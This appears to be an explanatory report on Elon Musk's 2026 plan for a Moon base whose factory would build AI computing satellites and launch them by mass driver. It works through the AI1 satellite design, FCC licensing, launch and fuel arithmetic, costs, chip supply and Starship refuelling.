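# Elon Musk's plan for a Moon base and a lunar factory that launches AI satellites

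## What Musk proposed, and how the plan took shape

Elon Musk, chief executive of the rocket company SpaceX, plans to build a permanent base on the Moon and make AI satellites there. An AI satellite is a small data center in space, with AI chips, solar panels to power them, radiators to cool them and laser links to other satellites. A factory at the base would make most of each satellite from regolith, the loose dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. A mass driver, a long track of electromagnets, would then accelerate the finished satellite to launch speed without a rocket. Musk calls the base Moonbase Alpha, after the television series *Space: 1999*. The equipment to start the base would have to arrive on Starship, SpaceX's large rocket, which is designed to be fully reusable.

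Musk wants to build on the Moon because he expects AI computing to outgrow Earth's electricity supply, and later what rockets can lift from Earth. He laid out most of the plan within about ten days in February 2026, in a memo, an interview, a social media post and a talk to staff.

### Computing power in watts

Musk gives the size of the plan in watts, as data center builders commonly do. Chips get faster every year, so "a million chips" means little without a date. Power is a steadier measure because it limits how many chips of a given kind an operator can run and determines how much generating and cooling equipment is needed.

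Musk gave a worked example in *Elon Musk*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, which Ma (2026) dated to Thursday 5 February. Musk's AI company, xAI, estimates that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about 300 megawatts of generating capacity, so 330,000 need roughly a gigawatt. That is about three kilowatts per chip, of which the chip itself draws only part. The rest covers networking, storage and ordinary processors, cooling in the hottest hour of the year (as much as 40% extra in Memphis, where xAI has its largest site), and spare generators for use during servicing (another 20 to 25%). A satellite has no gas turbines to service and no hot weather to allow for, so a gigawatt in space would probably run a somewhat different number of chips from a gigawatt in Tennessee. The unit is still good enough for order-of-magnitude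 estimates, which is how Musk uses it.

A terawatt is a thousand gigawatts. Musk told Patel that the whole United States uses about half a terawatt of electricity on average. AI data centers account for a small part of that. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that they used about four gigawatts in 2024 and will use 123 gigawatts by 2035. Patel put the world's AI computing at 20 to 25 gigawatts at the time of the interview, so one terawatt would be forty or fifty times as much.

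Musk usually speaks of terawatts *per year*. A watt is already a rate of energy use, so "per year" refers to the capacity added each year. If SpaceX launched a terawatt per year and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet's capacity would level off at five terawatts. Musk made this distinction to xAI's staff about a smaller figure: "Not cumulative, I mean per year."

### From side project to business plan

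Musk was using the name Moonbase Alpha by 2017, though not for anything like a factory. In July of that year, according to The Space Review, he told a conference that a base on the Moon was the way to get the public "really fired up". A few months later, at the International Astronautical Congress in Adelaide, he said the rocket he was then designing, a predecessor of Starship, could support such a base, which he called Moonbase Alpha. He complained that it was 2017 and there should already be a lunar base.

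The idea had changed little by May 2025. Speaking at Starbase, SpaceX's launch site in Texas, Musk listed Moonbase Alpha among the "cool things" the company could do "along the way" to Mars and imagined it as a "gigantic science station". He then returned to his main subject, a campaign to send 500 landers to Mars in 2033, each with 300 tons of cargo.

Musk had made the industrial version of the plan public by December 2025. On 7 December, the investor Cathie Wood posted a model that valued SpaceX at close to $2.5 trillion by 2030, and Musk replied that there was another factor to consider. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Targets 1 Megaton Per Year For AI Satellites* (2025), he wrote that a million tons of AI satellites a year would add 100 gigawatts of computing, and he also mentioned satellite factories on the Moon and a mass driver to launch the satellites. Musk had therefore mentioned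 the lunar factory at least eight weeks before the February 2026 memo that many reports treat as its origin.

That same week, on Friday 12 December, SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told employees in a message quoted by The Space Review that the company was preparing for a possible public stock offering. He listed four things the money would pay for: a much higher flight rate for Starship, AI data centers in space, Moonbase Alpha, and missions to Mars with and without crews. Seven months earlier, Musk had called the base a cool thing to do along the way. Johnsen also warned that the timing and valuation of the offering were "still highly uncertain".

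### The memo of 2 February 2026

SpaceX announced on 2 February that it was acquiring xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Musk explained the acquisition in a signed memo on SpaceX's website. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* reproduces most of the memo.

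Most of the memo concerns satellites launched from Earth. A few days earlier, SpaceX had applied for permission to fly up to a million of them. Musk estimated that a ton of satellite should support 100 kilowatts of computing, so launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts a year. He saw a path from there to one terawatt a year. All the world's rockets together carried about 3,000 tons of payload to orbit in 2025, he estimated, so adding 100 gigawatts a year would mean launching more than 300 times as much.

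Near the end, Musk turns to the Moon. Once SpaceX has learned to refuel Starship in space, the rocket could land large amounts of cargo there. That would make possible a permanent settlement for science and manufacturing, with factories that could turn lunar material into satellites. With those factories and a mass driver, Musk wrote, one could "put 500 to 1000 TW/year of AI satellites into deep space" and so "meaningfully ascend the Kardashev scale". The scale ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. A Type II civilization uses the full power of its star. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* notes that humanity has not reached even Type I.

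The lunar figure is 500 to 1,000 times the most Musk thought possible from Earth, and he gave no calculation for it in the memo.

Three days later, Musk gave Patel and Collison a little more detail. He thought SpaceX could reach about a terawatt a year from Earth "before you start having fuel supply challenges for the rocket". The case for the Moon depends on this limit, since without it there would be no need for a factory anywhere else, but Musk spent only one sentence on it. He thought "probably a petawatt per year" was possible with a mass driver on the Moon. A petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, the top of the range in the memo. Collison seems to have been surprised ("I'm sorry, you manufacture the satellites on the moon?"). Musk answered that the factory would make solar cells and radiators from lunar silicon and aluminum, and that the chips could come from Earth because they weigh little.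 He also compared the plan to a video game in which the next level is always "difficult but not impossible" to reach.

### The Moon ahead of Mars

On Sunday 8 February, just before the Super Bowl, Musk posted on X that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon". SpaceX had focused on Mars for most of its existence, and Musk had earlier dismissed the Moon as a distraction. He now thought a city on the Moon could be built in less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) quotes the post in full.

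Musk argued that builders could try again more often on the Moon than on Mars. Earth and Mars line up for a flight once every 26 months, and the trip takes six months. SpaceX could launch to the Moon every 10 days, and the trip would take two days. A team that sent a faulty machine to Mars would have to wait more than two years to send a corrected one. For the Moon, the orbits would allow another launch within days, so, Musk wrote, "we can iterate much faster". He still planned to start work on a Mars city in "about 5 to 7 years".

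The argument is sound, but it cannot explain the timing, because the orbits were no different in the years when SpaceX preferred Mars, as The Space Review points out. One possible cause is a White House order of December 2025, which called for Americans to land on the Moon by 2028 and to begin an outpost there by 2030. SpaceX has held a $2.9 billion NASA contract since 2021 to build the lander for such a mission, and the lander was running years late. SpacePolicyOnline thought it unclear how much this influenced Musk. Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* names the xAI merger and the orbital data centers as further possible causes. Musk's target dates for Mars had also been slipping for a decade. In 2016 he suggested a landing by 2018, later he said 2022, and in 2025 he was aiming to send five uncrewed Starships in 2026. Mars advocates objected to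 the switch to the Moon at once.

In the post, Musk gave survival as the purpose and mentioned neither AI nor satellites. The next day he added that a settlement on the Moon would quickly protect life against a disaster on Earth. This justification differs from the one in the memo and calls for a different kind of base. A city that could survive without Earth must grow its own food and make its own chips, while a satellite factory can run largely on robots and import its chips for as long as the rockets keep flying. Succeeding at one would not mean succeeding at the other, though Musk treats them as a single project and they could perhaps share roads, power and landing pads.

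### "You have to go to the moon"

Musk presented the combined plan to xAI's employees at a meeting that week. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* dates the meeting to the night of Tuesday 10 February, while Bloomberg Government's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 11 February, the day xAI posted the video on X. Most of the 45 minutes went to the company's reorganization after two co-founders had left, and the last few minutes went to the Moon.

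Musk described the plan in stages. Data centers in Earth orbit would follow those on the ground, with SpaceX launching 100 to 200 gigawatts of capacity a year, perhaps rising to a terawatt. "But what if you want to go beyond a mere terawatt per year?" he asked. "In order to do that you have to go to the moon." Factories there would build the satellites, and a mass driver, which he admitted people mostly know from science fiction, would be "shooting AI satellites into deep space".

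One number from the talk needs correcting. In the transcript published with *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets* (2026), Musk tells the staff that the Moon would allow an output "several orders of magnitude greater", which he puts at "a thousand gigawatts or more per year". But a thousand gigawatts is one terawatt, the amount he had just called "mere". Shaikh (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Maybe We'll Meet Aliens,' Reaffirms Lunar Mass Driver*, also reported 1,000 gigawatts, so the error is probably Musk's and not the transcriber's. He very likely meant a thousand terawatts, which would match both the memo and the petawatt he had mentioned to Patel.

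Musk has kept to the plan since. He showed an animation of satellites leaving the lunar surface in March, Fortune (2026) reported. SpaceX described the factories and the mass driver in the filings for its June stock offering. On 4 August, in SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company, he told shareholders that the company would "land a lot of tonnage on the moon" and build factories there with the help of robots. Gerut (2026) reports in *‘Pure insanity’* that he also conceded on the call that this "sounds totally nuts".

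### Deep space, and the missing details

Musk said in the memo, in the interview and at the staff meeting that the lunar satellites would go to "deep space". Press accounts often have them going into orbit, which most readers will take to mean orbit around Earth. Quartz, for example, described a "space catapult" that would launch them "into orbit". They are easy to confuse with the satellites launched from Earth, which would circle it at heights of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. The Moon-built satellites would be a separate fleet farther out, though Musk did not specify where. A satellite a thousand kilometers up can return an answer almost at once, but radio or laser signals to one in its own orbit around the Sun could take minutes each way. Such a satellite would suit long computations better than conversation.

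The destination is one of many things Musk left open. He gave no schedule for the factory in February. The Space Review searched the filings, memos and presentations and found only a remark that a lunar city might be possible within a decade, and Musk has called his schedules "aspirational". In August, according to Scientific American, he would say only that the factories would come faster than people think. He gave no budget for the base, the factory or the mass driver in the memo, the post or the staff meeting. He also presented no design. Newser's *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon* noted that he offered no details of how the facility would be built, and Mogensen wrote in *Scientific American* that it was unclear what form even the Earth-launched satellites would take.

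The plan is hard to assess without a design, because "a factory on the Moon" could mean very different things. According to Quartz, it could be anything from a small shed where machines assemble parts from Earth to a complete industry, some 238,000 miles away, that mines, refines, manufactures and repairs its own equipment. Musk's remarks about lunar silicon and aluminum suggest the complete industry, with chips as the main import. The closest thing to a date in the early coverage was for a much smaller step. The Nation Thailand's *Moon First* (2026) reported that SpaceX aimed to land a first Starship on the Moon, without a crew, in March 2027.

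## The satellites to be launched from Earth first

Musk wants SpaceX to build AI satellites on Earth and launch them on Starship before the lunar factory takes over, but the company has yet to start. The case for going to the Moon depends partly on the satellites' design, because their weight affects how much computing Starship could lift. In February, SpaceX had published almost nothing about the design. On 8 June 2026, a few days before the company's shares began trading, Musk presented a first version called AI1 in a 30-minute video, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026).

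### One satellite, from sunlight to answers

Musk compared AI1 to a single rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a cabinet that draws about 140 kilowatts in a data center on the ground. AI1's computers would draw 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak. The satellite would span 70 meters (about 230 feet) and be 20 meters high when unfolded, according to SpaceX's product page, *Starmind*. Its span is slightly wider than a Boeing 747-8's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The same article puts its orbit at about 600 kilometers.

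Specific power, the computing power a satellite supports per tonne of its mass, is the most important figure for the larger plan. SpaceX gives 70 kilowatts per tonne for AI1, so the satellite would weigh about two tonnes. Musk's February estimate assumed 100 kilowatts per tonne. If AI1 only matches its published figure, SpaceX will have to launch over 40% more mass than Musk assumed for the same amount of computing.

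Solar panels make up most of the span. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels that turn a little under a fifth of it into electricity would need about 600 square meters to supply 150 kilowatts. The electricity runs the chips, which sit in an interchangeable module that SpaceX says will take any maker's processors. The chips turn nearly all of that electricity into heat.

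Outsiders doubt the cooling system more than any other part of the design. Data centers on Earth use air or water to carry heat away from their chips, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. "You essentially have these little volcanoes of servers," Ariel Ekblaw, co-founder of the company Rendezvous Robotics, said in Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026). AI1 would pump liquid from the chips through up to 110 square meters of fold-out radiators, with spare pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids.

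A rough calculation suggests that 110 square meters of radiator could be enough, with little to spare. A surface sheds heat at a rate of P = εσAT⁴, where A is the radiating area, T the temperature in kelvin, σ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε the emissivity, about 0.9 for a good coating. If the 110 square meters counts only one side of panels that radiate from both, the radiators would shed 120 to 150 kilowatts at roughly 50 to 70 °C, which is warm for a chip's coolant but probably workable. If it is the whole radiating surface, they would have to run at 110 to 130 °C, too hot for ordinary chips. Heat from the Sun and Earth would raise these temperatures somewhat.

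It would still be a large step beyond existing hardware. The International Space Station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Tom's Hardware. AI1 would shed around seven times as much per square meter, partly because the station's radiators run much cooler. Weight is also a difficulty. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, estimates that carbon-fiber radiators could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram of cooling equipment, against about 13 for the station's generation. At those rates AI1 would need between 400 and 900 kilograms of cooling equipment, a large but not absurd share of its two tonnes. At the station's rate it would need more than eleven tonnes. Forethought concludes that cooling is "more tractable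 than commonly assumed", but notes that nobody has deployed such radiators on the scale required.

AI1 would send its answers by laser to other AI satellites or to Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites, which would send them down to the ground. The laser links are the most proven part of the design. At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, linked by more than 23,000 lasers. Forethought expects the links to be too slow, at least early on, for training large AI models, which requires many thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Running a finished model to answer users' questions, called inference, is much easier to divide among separate racks.

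In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, SpaceX claims to have "already solved the hardest part" of developing AI satellites. It bases their design on its next Starlink internet satellite, the V3. The claim seems fair for the lasers, the mass production and the steering of thousands of satellites around one another, but less so for power and heat. By SpaceX's own account, an AI satellite would initially need about five times the solar output of a V3, and no V3 had flown when the company filed the prospectus.

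### Following the line between day and night

SpaceX plans to put most of the satellites in orbits that are almost always in sunlight. In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite spends about a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow, so it would have to carry heavy batteries or switch off its chips while in shadow.

A dawn-dusk orbit mostly avoids Earth's shadow. The satellite passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, crossing the equator at 6 in the morning and 6 in the evening local time, so the Sun is always off to one side. The orbit stays aligned this way because Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly turns the orbit's plane. At a height of 600 kilometers and a tilt of about 98 degrees, the plane makes one turn a year and so keeps pace with the Sun. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous. Without the bulge, the plane would keep its direction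 among the stars while Earth moved around the Sun, and within three months the satellite would be crossing the equator at noon and midnight.

SpaceX promises "continuous" power on its product page and "near-constant" sunlight in the prospectus. The prospectus is more accurate. Because Earth's axis is tilted, a satellite at 600 kilometers would spend up to about 20 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in shadow for some weeks around one solstice. Satellites in higher orbits would spend less time in shadow. Panels in orbit would still collect far more energy than panels of the same area on the ground. SpaceX says more than five times as much, and Forethought says three to five times.

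### Permission for a million

The satellites need a license because they would use radio for control signals and to supplement the lasers. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The company wanted to fly up to one million satellites at heights of 500 to 2,000 kilometers, some in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The Space Review explained that the sun-synchronous satellites would work around the clock and the others would handle peaks in demand. SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual deadlines for launching and the bond that backs them.

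The FCC approved the million satellites on 25 November 2026 and set generous deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). SpaceX must also report twice a year how many it has launched and retired. Whether the company has to launch the full million is unclear, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), but Neenan reads the 2040 date as a deadline for completing the constellation (*FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The approved orbits cover a narrower band than SpaceX had asked for. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives the band as 500 to 1,002 kilometers and the satellites' span as 70 to 75 meters, so the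 design may have grown slightly since June.

Astronomers objected, as did the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed", because so many large satellites would spoil observations of the night sky. Secure World had asked the FCC to examine how a much higher launch rate would affect the environment, and how so many satellites burning up at the end of their lives would affect the upper atmosphere. The FCC answered that the environment and astronomy lie outside its jurisdiction. Collisions are another worry, because every operator that wants constant sunlight wants the same narrow set of orbits. Some satellites could cross the equator northward at dawn and others at dusk. The two groups would follow the same twilight line in opposite directions, so one from each group could meet almost head-on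 if they shared an altitude.

A million satellites as powerful as AI1 would be far too few for SpaceX's plan. Together they would supply 120 gigawatts, and SpaceX hopes eventually to launch 100 gigawatts every year. If each satellite lasts five years, the figure Forethought takes from Starlink, SpaceX could keep a million in orbit by launching 200,000 a year, or 24 gigawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would require satellites four times as powerful as AI1, or about four million AI1-sized satellites in orbit and a new license. SpaceX's prospectus does mention "potentially millions of satellites."

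The company's target for the first launches is much earlier than the regulator's. In the prospectus, it expected to begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028". According to the product page, which seems to be newer because it includes the AI1 figures, the Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, Texas, is to allow the production and deployment of thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". Both dates are best cases. It would take about 8,300 AI1s to provide one gigawatt, roughly what SpaceX's two large data centers on the ground already provide.

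### From 100 gigawatts to a terawatt

SpaceX's long-term goal for launches from Earth is 100 gigawatts of new computing a year. The sum behind it is short:

flights per year = power added per year ÷ (specific power × payload per flight)

SpaceX designed the current version of Starship to carry 100 tonnes to orbit, so launching the million tonnes a year in Musk's memo would take 10,000 flights, or about 27 a day. By SpaceX's count, all the world's rockets put about 2,600 tonnes into orbit in 2025 (Musk had said 3,000), and SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in its history up to March 2026. By June, Starship had made 12 test flights but had not yet delivered a payload to orbit.

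One terawatt would require ten times as much, or ten million tonnes and 100,000 flights a year, with a Starship leaving about every five minutes. Musk says that going to the Moon becomes necessary at this level. The number of flights could easily change, because SpaceX expects a later Starship to carry 200 tonnes, and satellites could become lighter or heavier than the target.

| Specific power | Payload per flight | Flights for 100 GW a year | Flights for 1 TW a year |
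|---|---|---|---|
| 70 kW per tonne (AI1 as published) | 100 tonnes | 14,300 | 143,000 |
| 100 kW per tonne (SpaceX's target) | 100 tonnes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 kW per tonne | 200 tonnes | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 200 kW per tonne (hypothetical) | 200 tonnes | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The first row requires almost six times as many flights as the last for the same amount of computing, so the ceiling depends at least partly on engineering.

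Musk gave fuel as the reason for a ceiling near one terawatt. Forethought estimates that each Starship launch uses about 4,500 tonnes of liquid oxygen and methane. A little over a fifth of that is methane, so 100,000 flights would burn around 100 million tonnes of it, or 3 to 4% of the natural gas the world produces in a year. The propellant would cost some $90 billion at Forethought's prices. "Challenges" is a reasonable word for supplying that much fuel, but it isn't a hard limit. Fuel would become a hard limit at the petawatt a year that Musk hopes for from the Moon, because launching that much from Earth with the same rockets and satellites would take more than 30 times the world's gas output.

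Rockets would probably become a problem before fuel did. Forethought reports that SpaceX has discussed eventually building about 365 Starships a year. At that rate, 100,000 flights a year would require each one to fly about 270 times before wearing out. The record for the first stage of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket today, is 34 reflights, and its upper stage is not recovered. Disposing of old satellites could also be a problem. A fleet that gains ten million tonnes a year will, after five years, also be retiring ten million tonnes a year. SpaceX mentions moving some old satellites to "graveyard orbits", but satellites in low orbits normally burn up in the atmosphere, where meteoroids bring in only some tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Governments might well refuse to allow satellites to be burned up on that scale.

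One terawatt a year is therefore a rough guess at where launching from Earth becomes difficult, not a physical limit. SpaceX hasn't been consistent about where that point lies. In February Musk reserved the Moon for anything beyond a terawatt. In the prospectus, SpaceX says a lunar presence would enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth" and sets the goal for Earth launches at 100 gigawatts. It also says that about 10 gigawatts a year, or a thousand flights, would already make an attractive business. SpaceX could succeed at that level for decades without needing the Moon. Chips also do more work per watt with each generation, so demand for computing can grow much faster than demand for power.

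### Would it be cheaper than the ground?

No one will launch even 10 gigawatts a year unless it pays. In the February memo, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI "within 2 to 3 years", or by early 2029. SpaceX left that date out of the prospectus. It wrote instead that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less than those on the ground, and that putting computing in orbit will cost less than building other companies' data centers once Starship and the satellites are "fully deployed at scale".

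Moving data centers to space can save only a limited amount, because most of the money goes on chips. SpaceX cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that processors and other computing equipment make up about 70% of the cost of building a data center, and concedes that moving to space does not make them cheaper. Operators can save only on the other 30% (the building, the cooling, the grid connection) and on electricity. They must also pay for the satellite and its launch, and they cannot repair anything that breaks.

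Forethought estimated the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center over five years, assuming $25.6 billion of computing equipment in every case. A data center on the electricity grid came to $37.6 billion, and one with its own solar panels and gas turbines came to $36.8 billion on favorable assumptions. Orbital data centers came to $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50, though the cheaper cases also assume lighter equipment. Orbital data centers therefore cost about as much as those on the ground when launches cost around $100 per kilogram. Forethought puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram, and estimates that Starship would get down to about $93 if both of its stages flew ten times each.

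Google has its own plan, Project Suncatcher, for satellites carrying its AI chips in a dawn-dusk orbit. In their 2025 paper on the project, its researchers used a threshold of about $200 per kilogram and thought launch prices could reach it by the mid-2030s. They estimated that at $200, launching the satellites would cost about as much as a ground data center spends on electricity over the same period. This comparison is narrower than Forethought's and leaves out the price of the satellites themselves. SpaceX's published aim is a cut of "99% or more" from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, to $185 or less. That would meet Google's threshold but probably not pass Forethought's test.

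The result depends on specific power as well as launch price. In Forethought's slower scenario, 1,095 launches put up about 4 gigawatts, or only 24 kilowatts per tonne if each launch carries 150 tonnes. AI1's published figure is nearly three times as high. If SpaceX achieves it, a gigawatt will weigh about 14,000 tonnes and cost $1.4 billion to launch at $100 per kilogram, or $3.6 billion at $250. Orbit could then break even at a higher launch price than Forethought estimates. At today's price of $1,500 per kilogram, though, the launches would cost $21 billion, almost as much as the computing equipment.

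Broken chips are a bigger problem in orbit than on the ground, where operators replace them all the time, because SpaceX does not expect to service its satellites. It plans to test chips hard before launch and to route work around those that fail. Forethought assumes that satellites will lose 9% of their computing capacity every year, which it says would mean buying about 40% more launch capacity and supporting hardware over a satellite's life. Nobody has run AI chips in orbit in large numbers, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

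The engineer Andrew McCalip, quoted in Six Colors' *Are orbital data centers economically viable?* (2026), also thinks orbital data centers are physically possible and that only the economics are in doubt: "The answer is it's really close." Forethought expects them to become competitive three to five years after May 2026 if Starship's development stays on track, but to hold no meaningful share of the world's AI computing before 2030. Musk's date of 2029 is at the early end of that range. The cost claim is plausible, but it depends on a launch price that no rocket has come near. The predicted savings compared with the grid are also small, about 7% at $100 per kilogram and 19% at $50, so one bad assumption could eliminate them.

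### Chips for a terawatt

Even with cheap rockets, launching 100 gigawatts of satellites a year would require SpaceX to get new chips each year amounting to four or five times all the AI computing that existed in February 2026. Forethought suspects that by the time Starship can fly often enough, chips may be scarcer than launches.

SpaceX's answer is Terafab, a chip-making project it announced with Musk's car company, Tesla, in March 2026. The chipmaker Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, equivalent to 300 to 500 million of today's large AI processors at two to three kilowatts each. Terafab would put every stage of production in a single plant, including making the masks that carry a chip's pattern, the logic and memory chips, and the packages that join them. Chipmakers usually spread these steps over several companies and countries.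 SpaceX argues that having everything in one place would let its engineers test and correct designs much faster and develop chips suited to the conditions in space.

SpaceX and Tesla have so far agreed only on a "general framework", and the prospectus states that timelines, milestones and spending "have not yet been determined". SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its chips from other companies. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run a leading chip plant before, but Intel has, which is presumably why it is involved.

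The cost of the chips may be a harder limit than methane. At Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt, computing equipment for 100 gigawatts would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, while SpaceX's total capital spending in 2025 was about $21 billion. A terawatt would cost $25.6 trillion a year, not far short of the annual output of the US economy. Terafab would have to cut prices enormously before rockets from Earth became the bottleneck.

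A factory on the Moon would not remove this limit. Its chips would come from Earth, so every satellite built there would still need a rack's worth of processors from Terafab or a competitor. Terafab's goal is one terawatt of chips a year, which is also Musk's upper limit for launches from Earth. To use a lunar factory for anything larger, SpaceX would have to obtain several times as many chips as Terafab is supposed to make and fly them to the Moon.

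## Carrying cargo to the Moon and building a base

SpaceX would have to land excavators, furnaces, power equipment and robots on the Moon before the lunar factory could make its first solar panel, and then keep delivering chips from Earth for as long as the factory operated. Starship burns nearly all its propellant to reach Earth orbit, so it would have to refuel there before taking such heavy loads to the Moon.

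### Filling up in Earth orbit

SpaceX plans to use three versions of Starship (a depot, a tanker and a lander), according to *The Moon*, a page on its website. The depot goes up first and stays in orbit. It has larger tanks than an ordinary Starship and an outer surface meant to keep the propellant cold. Tankers then fly up one after another, dock with the depot, transfer their spare propellant and return to Earth for another load. The lander follows with its cargo, fills its tanks at the depot, leaves for the Moon, brakes into lunar orbit and descends. The Moon has no air to slow the lander, so its engines must do all the braking.

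NASA's crewed landings would be more complicated. Dinner (2026), in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need*, reports that the lander would refuel in two separate orbits, one of them a "final tanking orbit". A ship that refuels in a higher orbit has already done part of the climb, so it leaves with fuller tanks, but each tanker burns more of the propellant it carries to get there.

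The rocket equation gives a rough idea of how much propellant a cargo landing needs:

mass leaving Earth orbit ÷ mass landed = e^(Δv ÷ vₑ)

Δv is the total change in speed that the engines must provide, about 6 kilometers per second from low Earth orbit to the lunar surface. vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, about 3.7 kilometers per second for Starship's engines in a vacuum. With these values, the ship's mass before the burns is about five times its mass afterward. Assuming the empty lander weighs 100 tonnes, it must leave Earth orbit weighing about 1,000 tonnes to carry 100 tonnes of cargo, including about 800 tonnes of propellant. Eight tankers could supply that propellant if each delivered 100 tonnes and none evaporated.

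Most published estimates are higher. On 22 October 2026, Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, told a panel meeting that one crewed landing would take 22 refuelling flights. Neither NASA nor the panel explained the figure, and Musk replied on X that the true number would be six to eight, according to Profeta (2026) in *SpaceX pode precisar de 22 lançamentos para abastecer a Starship em órbita*. In March, NASA's inspector general had estimated 10 to 20, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026). The estimates have hardly narrowed in three years. In November 2023, a NASA official put the number of launches in the "high teens", according to *At Least 15 Starship Launches Needed to Execute Artemis III Lunar Landing* (2023).

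These estimates are for a lander that carries astronauts and must take off again with enough propellant to reach lunar orbit. A cargo lander can stay where it lands, so the estimate of 22 is probably too high for the factory's deliveries. The number also depends on how much propellant each tanker carries. Musk has long assumed more than 100 tonnes, and Teslarati reported that he had earlier argued eight tankers would be enough if each carried 150 tonnes.

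Evaporation could matter even more. Starship burns liquid oxygen and liquid methane, which slowly boil away as sunlight warms the tanks, so the depot loses propellant while it waits for the next tanker. Roughly:

tankers needed = propellant needed ÷ (load per tanker − daily loss × days between tankers)

Suppose a mission needs 800 tonnes of propellant and a tanker delivers 100 tonnes every six days, the interval NASA mentioned in 2023. SpaceX would need eight tankers if no propellant evaporated, 12 if the depot lost 5 tonnes a day, and 20 if it lost 10 tonnes a day. These loss rates are hypothetical, because SpaceX has not said publicly how it will limit evaporation, but they show how competent people could arrive at such different tanker counts. Flying more often would help as much as better insulation. With a tanker every three and a half days, SpaceX would need only 13 even if the depot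 lost 10 tonnes a day.

### Ten landings for a 1,000-tonne factory

SpaceX has not published a weight for the factory. If it weighed 1,000 tonnes, about two and a half times the mass of the International Space Station, delivering it would take ten Starship landings, based on SpaceX's statement that Starship will land up to 100 tonnes at a time. Each landing requires one launch for the lander and one for each tanker.

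| Source of estimate | Tankers per landing | Launches for 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2026 | 6 to 8 | 70 to 90 |
| NASA's inspector general, March 2026 | 10 to 20 | 110 to 210 |
| Precourt, October 2026 | 22 | 230 |

SpaceX would need at least one more launch for the depot, or ten more if each landing required a new one.

A tonne on the Moon therefore takes 7 to 23 times as much launch capacity as a tonne in low Earth orbit. The same multiplier applies to the chips and other parts that SpaceX would have to keep sending to the factory. On Musk's lowest tanker estimate, a Moon-built satellite would save rocket flights only if less than about 14% of its mass came from Earth. On Precourt's estimate, the limit would be about 4%. These limits don't account for the flights that delivered the factory.

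The cost is harder to estimate. SpaceX advertises cargo deliveries to the lunar surface from 2028 at $100 million per tonne. Delivering the factory would cost $100 billion at that price, but SpaceX would not charge itself the list price. At $100 per kilogram to Earth orbit, Forethought's rough break-even price for orbital data centers, a 100-tonne launch would cost $10 million, and the launches in the table would cost $0.7 billion to $2.3 billion. At today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, they would cost $10 billion to $35 billion. SpaceX would also have to pay for ten landers, which could not return to Earth because SpaceX leaves off the heat shield and flaps to save weight. Their empty hulls might be useful as tanks or shelters.

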